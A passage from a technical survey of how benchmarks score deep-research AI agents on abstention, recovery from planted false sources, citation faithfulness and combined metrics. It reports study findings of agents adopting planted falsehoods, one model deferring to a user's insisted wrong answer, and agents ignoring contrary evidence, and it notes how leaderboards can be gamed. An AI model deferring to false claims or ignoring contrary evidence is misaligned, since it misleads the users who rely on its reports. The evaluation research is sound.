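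In Appendix B, Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice and suggest $0.5-\rho$ as a possible credit for running out of searches. This gives 0.5 when all the evidence is bad, 0 when half of it is, and −0.5 when none of it is. The last value is lower than the score for a confident error. GPT-5-mini at high effort ran out of searches in 32.0 percent of the undegraded runs, so its score across those undegraded runs would fall from 0.63 to 0.47. A credit of $0.5(1-\rho)$ would still favour explicit abstention without going below zero.

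Another option is to leave RAS as it is and divide an agent's cost by it. The cost of a run is the number of tokens the agent generates, plus a quarter of those it reads, plus 500 for each search. At 0 percent quality, GPT-5-mini used about 58,000 units per point of RAS at high effort and 3,300 at low effort, so this measure does penalize long, fruitless searches. According to Appendix B, 500 per search suits a paid web service but would be too much for a cheap local index.

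The search limit also affects the score. If all the documents are false and the limit is one search, any agent that tries to search a second time earns full credit. Rousseau and colleagues found that a limit of about 10 searches may be enough for informative rankings by RAS, whereas rankings by accuracy stabilized only after about 50.

How a benchmark scores silent inaction can affect its model rankings. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests when agents should refrain from acting, found that in 17.8 percent of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no critical action but gave no sign that anything was wrong. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because they give the user nothing to act on. Giving them half credit barely changed the order of the 17 models (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means the same order). Full credit lowered the correlation to 0.809 and raised Kimi K2.5's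 score by 24.1 points.

### Recovering and never being misled

All these scores depend on how a run ends, so an agent that never believed the trade magazine about the Tarn Street repair gets the same credit as one that believed it at first but corrected itself before answering.

The difference matters for predicting how the two agents will do elsewhere. Let $m$ be the share of runs in which an agent adopts a false conclusion at some point, and $c$ the share of those in which it later replaces it with the right answer. If false conclusions are the only source of error, its final error rate is

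$$e=m(1-c).$$

An agent with $m=0.2$ and $c=0$ has the same 20 percent error rate as one with $m=0.8$ and $c=0.75$. But if a false document arrives too late to be corrected, as in the test where Zhu and colleagues added it just before the agent started writing, the first agent's error rate would stay at 20 percent and the second's would rise to 80 percent.

To separate $m$ from $c$, an evaluator needs to know what the agent believed during the run. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), a test of whether visual agents can work out who they are, records each agent's guess before and after it sees a mirror. It reports how often agents guessed wrongly before the mirror appeared and calculates the correction rate over only those runs. It counts a run as corrected if the right answer appears at any later point, even if the agent then returns to a wrong one. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too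 Soon*, instead runs the same task several times and compares the model's internal states at a given step. If the states are already very similar early on, the model may have settled on an interpretation, but the similarity doesn't show whether that interpretation is right.

### Blocking and undoing early conclusions

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, track conclusions through whole research runs. They added a control layer to LangChain's Open Deep Research that records how sources, evidence, claims and draft passages depend on one another. A commitment is an intermediate conclusion that the agent accepts and builds on. Before each one, GPT-4o estimates four quantities between 0 and 1: how far the commitment would narrow the competing explanations ($\kappa$), how much contrary evidence it would suppress ($\lambda$), how costly it would be to undo ($\gamma$), and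 how likely later research is to expose a mistake ($TC$). The layer blocks the commitment if

$$\frac{\kappa+\lambda+\gamma}{3}\,(1-TC)>0.35.$$

If later research has an even chance of exposing a mistake, the other three quantities must average more than 0.7 for the layer to block a claim. The layer also blocks any claim with substantial evidence both for and against it.

After accepting a commitment, the layer watches for contradictions. Its belief in a claim is

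$$\beta=\sigma(\beta_0+M_{\text{supp}}-M_{\text{con}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_0$ is a starting value. The two masses $M$ add up the supporting and contradicting evidence, with the strength of each piece multiplied by the reliability of its source. When a strong contradiction from a reliable source brings the belief below 0.5, the layer performs a rollback. It retracts the commitment, marks dependent draft passages as stale, and keeps findings that have independent support.

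Suppose the magazine's article supports the claim that the Tarn Street repair finished under budget with a strength of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.6, which gives a supporting mass of 0.48. The audit contradicts the claim with a strength of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.95, which gives a contradicting mass of 0.855. With $\beta_0=0$, the belief is 0.41 and the layer retracts the claim. But if another website copies the magazine's article, the supporting mass doubles because the formula doesn't account for whether sources are independent. The belief then rises to 0.53 and the layer keeps the false claim.

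Abaskohi and colleagues used 100 tasks from each of two benchmarks, DRBench and LiveDRBench, and ran each configuration three times. They tested four models overall, but only GPT-4o, now an old model, in the experiments on early evidence and starting beliefs. They report three measures of what happened during a run:

- Resistance is the share of runs in which the agent does not commit to an injected claim before finding independent support on the web.
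- The premature-commitment rate is the share of accepted commitments that evidence collected later in the same run invalidates.
- The rollback rate shows how often the layer retracts a commitment.

Resistance rose from 43.8 to 72.4 percent when the injected evidence supported a proposition about the research question, and from 38.2 to 76.0 percent when it contradicted the proposition. A model wrote these propositions, and nobody established whether they were true. Resistance is therefore a useful measure of whether an agent waits for independent evidence, but not of whether it rejects falsehoods.

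The experimenters also varied the agent's initial belief. They had a model propose five competing answers, then started some runs from the most plausible one and others from the least plausible.

| Starting belief | Premature commitments without the layer | With the layer | Rollback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposition, no alternatives | 31.7% | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Most plausible of five answers | 24.0% | 8.5% | 6.3% |
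| Least plausible of five answers | 46.4% | 20.2% | 15.1% |

These reductions come mostly from preventing early conclusions rather than correcting them. With rollback on but blocking off, the premature-commitment rate was 31.2 percent, about the same as without the layer. The rate counts every commitment that later evidence invalidates, even if the agent then retracts it. Correction did improve the reports. On DRBench, rollback without blocking raised recall, the share of reference findings that a report contains, from 16.5 to 17.8 percent. Blocking alone raised it more, to 19.0 percent, and adding rollback to blocking brought it to 19.6 percent.

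An agent can also get a low premature-commitment rate by stopping its search as soon as it commits, because it then finds nothing to invalidate the commitment. Later evidence can also be wrong. If the audit came first and the layer rated a false article as highly reliable, that article could trigger a rollback of the true conclusion. Abaskohi and colleagues describe a more direct test of correction, in which the evidence supports one answer until the agent commits to it and the agent then receives strong evidence for another. They report no separate results for this test.

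### Failed corrections and unnecessary ones

Pagadala and colleagues start from a known error, so they don't have to detect when an agent adopts a false conclusion. They replay a model's own earlier wrong answer and supply passages that contain the right one. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, gpt-oss-120b no longer answered correctly on 67 questions that it had got right without that pressure. It abstained on 34 of them, repeated the error on 19, gave a different wrong answer on 12 and gave no single answer on 2. Nemotron, by contrast, repeated the error on 166 of the 383 questions that it had previously answered correctly. An accuracy score would not show that gpt-oss-120b mostly became too cautious while Nemotron mostly deferred to the user.

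In the same researchers' search tests, Nemotron often failed to finish even when it had the decisive passage, but 21 of the 26 readable answers it gave were right. Its main difficulty there was finishing, not correcting its answer, which is another reason to separate outcomes. Pagadala and colleagues recommend reporting corrections, abstentions and unfinished runs separately, each as a share of all runs.

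Agents also leave contrary evidence unused in ordinary failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used a Claude model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure. Agents acted on it in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19, and received it but never mentioned it in 41. Agents that noticed they were stuck and made a new plan typically kept the belief that had caused the problem. Because the sample excludes runs in which an agent corrected itself in time, it cannot be used to estimate a recovery rate.

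Tests of correction also need cases in which the agent should keep its answer. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody had priority. After all the models had chosen correctly, the researchers withdrew the statement that the chosen candidate had priority. The models switched correctly 93.1 percent of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but kept the right answer only 46.7 percent of the time when the original candidate did. Asking for a brief explanation before the answer raised the latter rate to 74.5 percent.

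These were language models, not agents, and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to research agents. But a research agent faces the same choice whenever it discards a source. If it learns that a blog post about the Tarn Street repair is unreliable, it should drop the post but keep the £4.6 million figure, because the audit still supports it. A benchmark that rewards an agent only for changing its conclusions would give a good score to one that dropped both the post and the figure.

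## Combining citation and robustness measures in one score

Someone choosing a research agent may find its citation accuracy in one benchmark and how often it defers to misleading sources in another. A single score would make agents easier to rank, but its designer has to decide how much accurate citations can make up for false conclusions.

### Four combinations of citation and conclusion

A report's main conclusion can be true or false, and the source cited for it may or may not support it. The Tarn Street repair, which ran over budget, can illustrate all four combinations.

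| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Citation supports it** | "Over budget", citing the minutes and the audit | "Under budget", citing the trade magazine |
| **Citation does not support it** | "Over budget", citing the notice of the reopening | "Under budget", citing the audit |

Both sentences in the first row pass a citation check, and both in the first column pass a robustness test. An agent that states the trade magazine's claim as fact and cites it accurately therefore passes the citation check but fails the robustness test.

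Believing the magazine could even improve the agent's citation accuracy. The "under budget" claim appears in a single sentence of the article, so almost any verifier will confirm the citation. The true conclusion depends on the minutes and the audit together, so a verifier that reads one page at a time would reject both citations.

### Separate verdicts in CompareDR

CompareDR, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, judges whether a citation supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. When a judge doubts a claim that could change a score, a verifier first reads the pages cited for it. The verifier labels the citation as supported, partly supported, contradicted, lacking sufficient material or not cited, and gives a separate verdict on the fact. If the fact is still uncertain, CompareDR runs a limited search for more sources, then prompts the verifier again, asking only about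 the fact and stating that the citation verdict is final.

The judge then receives the findings and either keeps its score or changes it. If it changes the score, it has to name the premise that changed. For the wine report that cited a study of the wrong machine, the judge lowered one evidence rating from 4 to 3 out of 5. Another task allowed only research from before May 2024, and a report cited a study dated simply "2024". The verifier found that the journal had published it on 27 September, and the judge again lowered the rating from 4 to 3.

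The two verdicts do not survive as separate numbers. Both feed into a category called Evidence, which also covers the quality of the sources, and the report's total is

$$0.3\,\text{Responsiveness}+0.3\,\text{Evidence}+0.2\,\text{Insight}+0.2\,\text{Readability}.$$

One bad citation hardly affects this total. Lowering an evidence rating from 4 to 3 takes 25 points off that rating on a 100-point scale, but a task has 2.65 such ratings on average, and together they make up only half of the Evidence score. Comparisons between pairs of reports make up the other half. On a typical task, the lower rating would reduce the report's total by about 1.4 points and the system's average over its 40 reports by about 0.04 points.

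Wu and colleagues also compared their judge with a human reviewer on 80 pairs of reports. The judge matched the reviewer's overall preference on 69 pairs, whether or not it used the verifier's findings. The findings may still be useful, because the reviewer saw only the question, the definitions and the two reports, and could easily have missed a bad citation. Agreement with the reviewer is therefore a weak measure of how well a judge catches bad citations.

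### Averages, products, minimums and thresholds

Let $F$ be an agent's citation faithfulness and $R$ its robustness, defined here as the share of tasks it answers correctly despite a misleading source. Suppose hypothetical agent A has $F=0.90$ and $R=0.30$, while hypothetical agent B has $F=0.70$ and $R=0.55$.

| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | $(F+R)/2$ | 0.60 | 0.625 |
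| Product | $FR$ | 0.27 | 0.385 |
| Geometric mean | $\sqrt{FR}$ | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Harmonic mean | $2FR/(F+R)$ | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Minimum | $\min(F,R)$ | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Threshold | pass if $F\ge0.80$ and $R\ge0.50$ | Fail | Fail |

B scores higher under every rule except the threshold, but its lead ranges from 0.025 with the average to 0.25 with the minimum. The average and the geometric mean can also be weighted, as $wF+(1-w)R$ and $F^{w}R^{1-w}$, where $w$ is between 0 and 1 and sets the importance of faithfulness.

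The rules also give developers different incentives. Suppose A's developer can raise either faithfulness from 0.90 to 1.00 or robustness from 0.30 to 0.40. The average goes up by 0.05 either way. The geometric mean goes up by 0.03 for the gain in faithfulness and 0.08 for the gain in robustness, because it responds to proportional change. The minimum goes up only if robustness improves. Neither change gets A past the threshold, so a developer who cared only about passing would gain nothing from either.

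An average can hide complete failure on one measure if the scores on others are high. Ben Avraham and colleagues average six measures, including factuality and citation integrity. On one of their three question sets, Tongyi Deep Research scored 0 on citation integrity and one other measure, but its six scores still average 37 out of 100. A product or geometric mean of the same scores would be 0.

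A product of two rates is easiest to interpret when the second is measured only on the cases the first one counts. For example, the false-conclusion adoption rate is reach times adoption after exposure. Faithfulness is usually a share of citations and robustness a share of tasks, so neither is measured within the other, and A's 0.27 is not a share of anything.

Even if both measures were shares of reports, multiplying them would not reliably give the share that pass both tests. Suppose 90 percent of A's reports have a faithful citation for the main conclusion and 30 percent have a true conclusion. The share with both could be anywhere from 20 to 30 percent for A, and the range for B is 25 to 55 percent. The products, 27 and 38.5 percent, are correct only if the two results are independent, which is doubtful when false conclusions are easier to cite than true ones. A could even have a larger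 share of reports that pass both tests, 30 percent against B's 25, although B has the higher average, product and minimum.

### Trustworthy coverage

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, uses a product to score a small agent that runs on a laptop. The agent's language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has four billion parameters. Each of the 63 tasks comes from a machine-learning paper published in 2025. The agent receives a question based on the paper's title and abstract and writes a cited brief, and the correct sources are the papers that the original authors cited, about 18 per task. The score is

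$$\text{Trustworthy coverage}=\text{faithfulness}\times\text{citation recall},$$

where faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their sources support, and citation recall is the share of the correct papers that the agent cites.

Chaganti varied how much of each source the model could read, and whether it received the correct papers or had to search for them.

| Sources | Characters shown per source | Faithfulness | Citation recall | Trustworthy coverage |
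|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct papers supplied | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Agent's own search | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| Correct papers supplied | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |
| Agent's own search | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |

With 1,500 characters per source, faithfulness was the same in both set-ups, and only recall shows that the searching agent missed more of the relevant papers. With 400 characters, the searching agent was more faithful but had lower trustworthy coverage. A developer couldn't work out what to fix from either number alone, because showing the model more text improved faithfulness, but finding more of the right papers required better retrieval.

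Chaganti tried several ways of repairing a brief after the model had written it, such as deleting unsupported claims or moving their citations to better sources. These repairs raised faithfulness but lowered recall, so the product of the two, trustworthy coverage, stayed near 0.19 and did not show the trade-off.

Multiplying the averages in the third row gives 0.350, not the reported 0.328. Chaganti probably multiplied the two measures for each task and then averaged the results. If so, the agent tended to be less faithful on tasks where it cited more of the correct papers. Researchers who publish such a product therefore need to state whether they multiplied before or after averaging.

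Trustworthy coverage doesn't measure uncited sentences, which made up 51 to 64 percent of the briefs. It doesn't measure robustness either, because Chaganti planted no false papers among the 1,062 documents.

### When a product rewards leaving citations out

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie et al., July 2026) scores Chinese legal research reports by multiplying ratings at two levels. For each citation, a judge rates whether the legal source exists ($E$), whether the report describes it faithfully ($D$) and whether it supports the claim ($A$). Trust is the average of $E\times D\times A$ over the report's citations. Multiplying makes sense here because all three conditions apply to the same citation, and a source that doesn't exist can't support anything.

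The final score, which ranges from 0 to 2, is

$$\text{Final}=(\text{Coverage}+\text{Support})\times\text{Trust}.$$

Coverage measures how many of the required issues the report discusses, and Support measures how much legal authority it provides, without checking whether each citation is reliable. The researchers set Trust to 1 for a report with no citations, reasoning that Support already penalizes the absence of sources.

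That penalty is too small. GPT-5 had a Coverage of 0.95, a Support of 0.19 and a Trust of 0.86, for a final score of 0.978. If it had covered the same issues without citing anything, Support would presumably have been 0 and Trust 1, for a final score of 0.953. That score is higher than those of three of the seven systems tested, including Qwen's deep research agent, which had the highest Support.

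The final score can also rise while citations become less reliable. Giving Qwen3.6-plus tools to search statutes and court cases raised its Support from 0.32 to 0.49 and its final score from 0.96 to 1.03, but Trust fell from 0.77 to 0.74. A lawyer might accept that trade for the extra cases, but couldn't see the drop in Trust from the final score alone.

*Dr. Bench* (2025) limits the effect of citations by multiplying a report's score by a factor between 1 and $1+\eta$. The factor grows as the report cites more sources from a recommended list or from the same websites as those sources. If $\eta$ were 0.2, a report scoring 50 could rise to at most 60. Because the factor is never below 1, it cannot penalize a report for citing bad sources.

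### Checks, ratings and traps in the consulting benchmark

Few published scores cover both citations and misleading evidence. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, May 2026) presents one that does. For this benchmark, consultants wrote 70 tasks, each with two to four client files, and built in traps such as mismatched units, footnotes that contradict the main text, and placeholder figures. Three agents did the tasks, running on OpenAI's o3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors.

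In one task, a clothing company must ship 4,500 containers from Shenzhen to Rotterdam, either under a fixed contract or at market rates plus fuel. The fixed contract costs $2,200 per container, or $9.90 million in total. The market rate is $1,100 per container, or $4.95 million, and each container requires 1.8 tons of fuel. The client's policy file gives a fuel price of $400 per ton but requires using the current market price.

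An agent that uses the $400 price from the policy file calculates a fuel cost of $3.24 million and a total of $8.19 million, so it recommends the market option. At a current price of $620, fuel costs $5.02 million and the total is $9.97 million, which makes the fixed contract slightly cheaper than the market option. The agent's advice would therefore be wrong even if it cited the policy file accurately.

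The answer to this task depends on the date. The two options cost the same at about $611 per ton, which is within the $600 to $650 range that Asthana and colleagues expected. At $600 the market option would be cheaper, so an agent that looked up the price correctly would contradict the answer key. The key explicitly assumes a price above $612, so graders need to record the price on the day of the run.

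Experts grade each response in two ways. The first is a list of yes-or-no checks, about 15 per task, which cover the final answer, the trap, important figures and any required sources. Where a check depends on a citation, a second expert opens the source and confirms that it exists, supports the specific claim and is one the task allows. The second way is a set of ratings from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, execution and format. With $V$ as the percentage of checks passed, $r_i$ as the five ratings and $\bar r$ as their average, the Verifier-Rubric Score (VRS) is

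$$\text{VRS}=\begin{cases}0.5\,V+0.5\left(\dfrac{100\,\bar r}{3}\right) & \text{if every } r_i>0,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under a separate rule, a response is acceptable if it has no rating of 0, has an average rating of at least 2.5, and passes at least 80 percent of its checks.

The benchmark thus uses an average, a rule that sets some scores to zero, and a pass threshold. A response rated 3 on four criteria and 0 on data integrity, with 90 percent of its checks passed, would have a VRS of 85 without the zero rule but gets 0 with it. In the acceptance test, however, the rule is redundant, because a response with a rating of 0 can average at most 12/5, or 2.4, which is below the required 2.5. Asthana and colleagues noticed that the rule never changed a decision and kept it as a safeguard for future cases, but it cannot change one unless they lower the 2.5 requirement.

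The acceptance test can also pass a response that handles sources poorly. A response rated 1, or "poor", on data integrity and 3 on everything else averages 2.6 and can pass. If a task has 15 checks, a response can fail three of them, including the one for the trap, and still reach 80 percent. In the shipping task, falling for the trap would probably cause several failures, because the fuel price also affects the total and the recommendation. If a trap affects only one figure, a response could fall for it and still pass.

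| | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRS without the zero rule | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| VRS | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Responses with a rating of 0, out of 70 | 7 | 21 | 29 |
| Accepted responses, out of 70 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The figures in the paper's tables put o3 first, although some sentences in the text give the opposite order, apparently left over from an earlier version. The zero rule lowered Claude's score by almost 12 points and o3's by almost nothing. All seven of o3's affected responses had a rating of 0 on every criterion, so the rule could lower their scores only slightly. The agents' acceptance rates differ little, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

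VRS does not show how each agent handled traps or citations. To estimate this roughly, Asthana and colleagues had a language model classify the graders' comments. Claude missed a trap on 24 tasks and had hallucinated citations on 7. o3, which had the highest score, missed a trap on 10 tasks and had hallucinated citations on 11, the most of any agent. A simpler keyword classifier often disagreed with the language model's labels, so small differences between these counts mean little.

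The benchmark has no condition in which the agents do the same tasks without the traps, so it is also not a controlled test of robustness.

### How DRACO weighs accuracy against citations

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, devotes far more of its grading criteria to factual accuracy than to citations. Its 100 tasks are based on users' requests to Perplexity's research agent. Experts wrote an average of 39.3 criteria for each task.

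| Part of the rubric | Criteria per task | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | −500 to +20 |
| Breadth and depth | 8.6 | −100 to +10 |
| Presentation | 5.6 | −50 to +20 |
| Citation quality | 4.8 | −150 to +10 |

Accuracy has more than four times as many criteria as citation quality, and its largest positive weight is twice as high. The exact balance varies because every task has its own criteria and weights.

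A judge model decides whether the report meets each criterion. A negative criterion describes a fault, so "meeting" it costs points. If $m_i$ is 1 when the report meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight, then

$$\text{Normalized score}=100\times\max\!\left(0,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\sum_i m_iw_i}{\sum_i\max(0,w_i)}\right)\right).$$

*DRACO* also reports an unweighted pass rate, the percentage of positive criteria met and faults avoided, which can differ sharply from the normalized score. Suppose a task has 36 positive criteria worth 200 points in total and four negative ones. A report that meets 27 of the positive criteria, worth 150 points, and avoids every fault has a normalized score of 75 and a pass rate of 77.5 percent. If it instead commits one fault with a weight of −150, its normalized score falls to 0, but its pass rate falls only to 75 percent. Penalties this severe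 are rare outside medicine. In other fields, they typically range from −10 to −25.

Large penalties let a weighted sum work partly like a threshold, because good presentation can't make up for dangerous medical advice. But DRACO's citation criteria mainly reward citing primary documents, which is different from checking that each source supports its claim. A report could cite the Tarn Street audit, a primary document, for a figure that the audit doesn't contain.

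*TruthInsightBench* (2026), which tests agents that make scientific discoveries from raw data, uses a very different balance. It gives 80 percent of the score to the quality of the evidence for the agent's two best findings. An agent can score highly without matching the known result, since it might find something new, and matching that result doesn't guarantee a high score. This weighting is reasonable for open-ended research, where a correct guess without evidence is worth little. It would be risky in a test with planted falsehoods, because a false conclusion can have plenty of apparent evidence.

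A weakness of pass thresholds is that whether a system passes can depend on the judge model, as DRACO's results show. Perplexity's agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, but 50.4 with GPT-5.2. With a pass mark of 50, five of the seven systems would pass with Gemini as the judge and only one with GPT-5.2. The order of the systems changed much less, although it was not completely stable, contrary to what the paper states. OpenAI's o3 agent scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini as the judge and lower with the other two judges.

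### Reporting the measures separately

As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to combine citation faithfulness and recovery from a planted false source in one score. The consulting benchmark comes closest, but its score also covers calculation, relevance and format. Rousseau and colleagues' Reliability-Aware Score combines correct answers with abstention but leaves out citations.

Papers more often report these measures separately. Yu and colleagues follow DeepResearch Bench in treating report quality (RACE) and citations (FACT) as two dimensions. *DRNOISE* reports accuracy and deference separately and does not score citations. *Super Research* (2026) leaves its "Citation Health" measures out of the overall score and uses them to flag reports that rely too heavily on one source.

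Bi and colleagues measured both citation and robustness in the same runs and deliberately did not combine them. Their judges rate each run from 0 to 2 on six aspects: how the agent handles an invented brand, whether it recognizes the false evidence, whether it recovers after adopting a false claim about the brand, whether its important claims can be traced to reliable and independent evidence, whether its confidence matches the evidence, and whether the answer is useful. The traceability rating is broader than citation faithfulness but includes part of it.

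Separate GPT-5.5 judges score recovery and traceability. The recovery judge is told which brands are invented. The traceability judge receives only the question, the evidence available to the agent and the final answer, so it can't mark down a source just because the source was planted.

Their results show why recovery is hard to include in a combined score. Recovery can be scored only if the agent visibly adopted the false claim before its final answer. With the ordinary prompt, this gave 55 scorable runs for Kimi-K3, one for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for GPT-5.6-sol, whose logs contained no intermediate text. Counting a missing recovery score as 0 would lower GPT-5.6-sol's total because of its log format. Leaving recovery out only where it is missing would mean that the totals combined different measures for different agents.

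Very small samples cause a similar problem. When the prompt included a warning, only three runs across all ten models adopted the false claim from the most elaborate false pages and then found new independent evidence about it. Two of the three recovered, and one more recovery would have raised the rate from 67 to 100 percent. A score that gave recovery half the weight would then have risen by almost 17 points.

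Reporting the measures separately also lets users apply their own priorities. A lawyer who opens every source may prefer an agent with reliable links, while someone who reads only the summary depends more on correct conclusions. When Bi and colleagues added the warning, Kimi-K3 was the most robust model and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the most useful.

Reporting separate scores has disadvantages too. Users still have to choose an agent, and a developer can advertise whichever score looks best. For example, the legal product Farui had the highest Trust in Li and colleagues' test, at 0.91, but its Coverage was only 0.40 and its Support 0.03. A measure can also be left out. Bi and colleagues' main results table includes recovery but not traceability.

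Two separate averages also can't show how often an agent gets both things right. A benchmark could show this by testing both on the same reports and publishing the number in each of the four combinations. For agent A, 100 reports might divide in either of these ways:

| | Faithful and true | Faithful but false | Unfaithful but true | Unfaithful and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 20 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
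| Second possibility | 30 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

Both cases give 90 percent faithfulness and 30 percent robustness. In the first, better citations alone would make ten more reports fully sound. In the second, they would not make any more reports fully sound, because every report with a bad citation also has a false conclusion.

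## How the choice of weights changes rankings

Many leaderboards rank agents by a weighted average of their scores. For some groups of agents, every choice of weights gives the same order, but for others, moving a tenth of the weight from one measure to another changes the winner. With two agents and two measures, you can work out which is the case with simple algebra.

### Where two agents swap places

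Let $w$ be the weight on faithfulness $F$, with the rest on robustness $R$. Agent A's lead over agent B is then

$$L(w)=w(F_A-F_B)+(1-w)(R_A-R_B).$$

If A is better on both measures, it dominates B, and no weights can put B ahead. If A is better on faithfulness and B on robustness, A trails at $w=0$ and leads at $w=1$. Its lead changes at a constant rate in between, so the two agents swap places exactly once, at the crossing weight

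$$w^*=\frac{R_B-R_A}{(F_A-F_B)+(R_B-R_A)}.$$

Hypothetical agent A scores 0.90 on faithfulness and 0.30 on robustness, while agent B scores 0.70 and 0.55. They tie when the weight on faithfulness is 0.25/(0.20 + 0.25), or about 0.56. B leads narrowly with equal weights, but A leads by 0.02 when faithfulness gets 60 percent of the weight.

Few people have a considered view on whether faithfulness should make up 50 or 60 percent of a score. It is easier to decide how many points of robustness one point of faithfulness is worth. A is 20 points more faithful and B is 25 points more robust, so A suits anyone who values one point of faithfulness more than 1.25 points of robustness.

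Some agents cannot rank first on a weighted average, whatever the weights, even though no rival dominates them. Suppose a third agent scores 0.78 on faithfulness and 0.40 on robustness. It beats A only when the weight on faithfulness is below 0.45, and it beats B only when that weight is above 0.65, so it never beats both at once.

With three or more measures, A's lead is still the weighted sum of the gaps, and an agent that leads on every measure still wins under any weights. If each agent leads on at least one measure, they tie at many combinations of weights, so a single crossing weight no longer marks where the ranking changes.

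### Reweighting the DRNOISE results

We calculated the rankings below from the averages published in *DRNOISE*, giving weight $w$ to clean accuracy and $1-w$ to noisy accuracy.

| Weight on clean accuracy | Order of the five models |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.06 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiMo v2.5 |
| 0.06 to 0.68 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiMo v2.5, Qwen3-32B |
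| 0.68 to 0.98 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4, MiMo v2.5, Qwen3-32B |
| Above 0.98 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiMo v2.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B |

Gemini ranks first at every weight because it has the highest accuracy in both the clean and noisy conditions. Second place depends on the weights, since DeepSeek is 7.0 points better than GPT-5.4 in the clean condition but 14.7 points worse in the noisy one. The two tie when clean accuracy has a weight of 14.7/21.7, or about 0.68, and DeepSeek ranks second only above that weight.

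If an agent encounters no false document on a share $w$ of a user's questions and one like those in *DRNOISE* on the rest, the weighted average is the share of questions it answers correctly. DeepSeek would answer more questions correctly than GPT-5.4 if fewer than 32 percent involved such a document. At 5 percent, DeepSeek would get about 84 percent right and GPT-5.4 about 78 percent. These weights reflect only how common false documents are, so a user might still prefer GPT-5.4 if repeating a planted falsehood does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

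The choice of robustness measure affects the ranking more here than the weights do. Instead of noisy accuracy, a designer might use 100 minus the conditional deference rate, or 100 minus the drop in accuracy. Both sound like measures of robustness, and Qwen3-32B could rank first with either one.

| Second measure | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Weight on clean accuracy at which Qwen3-32B ranks first |
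|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy accuracy | 26.0 | 5.7 | None |
| 100 minus conditional deference | 27.4 | 38.7 | Below 0.12 |
| 100 minus the drop in accuracy | 29.7 | 92.7 | Below 0.43 |

Both figures make Qwen3-32B look better than it is, since it solves only 13 percent of the clean tasks. If 60 percent of the score rewarded a small drop, Qwen3-32B would rank first among the five models, even though Gemini solves twice as many tasks with the false document as Qwen3-32B solves without it.

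Deference is also measured only on the tasks each model solved, which differ between models, so adding it to clean accuracy combines shares of different sets of tasks. It works better to multiply clean accuracy by the share of solved tasks on which the model did not defer. This gives 26 percent for Gemini and 5 percent for Qwen3-32B, close to their noisy accuracies.

### Weights hidden in the scale

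A designer can change the real weights without touching the stated ones. One common step is to rescale each measure so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$x'=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}.$$

Suppose the weight on faithfulness is 0.6. On the raw scores, A beats B 0.66 to 0.64. If they are the only two agents, rescaling gives A 1 on faithfulness and 0 on robustness, gives B the reverse, and leaves A ahead 0.60 to 0.40. Now a weak agent C joins the leaderboard, with 0.20 on faithfulness and 0.40 on robustness.

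| Agent | Raw faithfulness | Raw robustness | Raw score | Rescaled faithfulness | Rescaled robustness | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

B now beats A by 0.83 to 0.60, although neither agent has changed. C stretched the range of faithfulness from 0.20 to 0.70 and left the range of robustness at 0.25. A's advantage in faithfulness therefore shrank to 0.29 on the new scale, while B's advantage in robustness still counts as a full 1.00. If $r_F$ and $r_R$ are the two ranges, the weight on faithfulness in terms of the original scores is

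$$w_{\text{eff}}=\frac{w/r_F}{w/r_F+(1-w)/r_R}=\frac{0.6/0.70}{0.6/0.70+0.4/0.25}=0.35,$$

which is below the crossing weight of 0.56. A developer who understood this could help one agent by entering a bad one. Rescaling against fixed limits, such as the lowest and highest possible scores, would prevent that, because the limits would not depend on who takes part.

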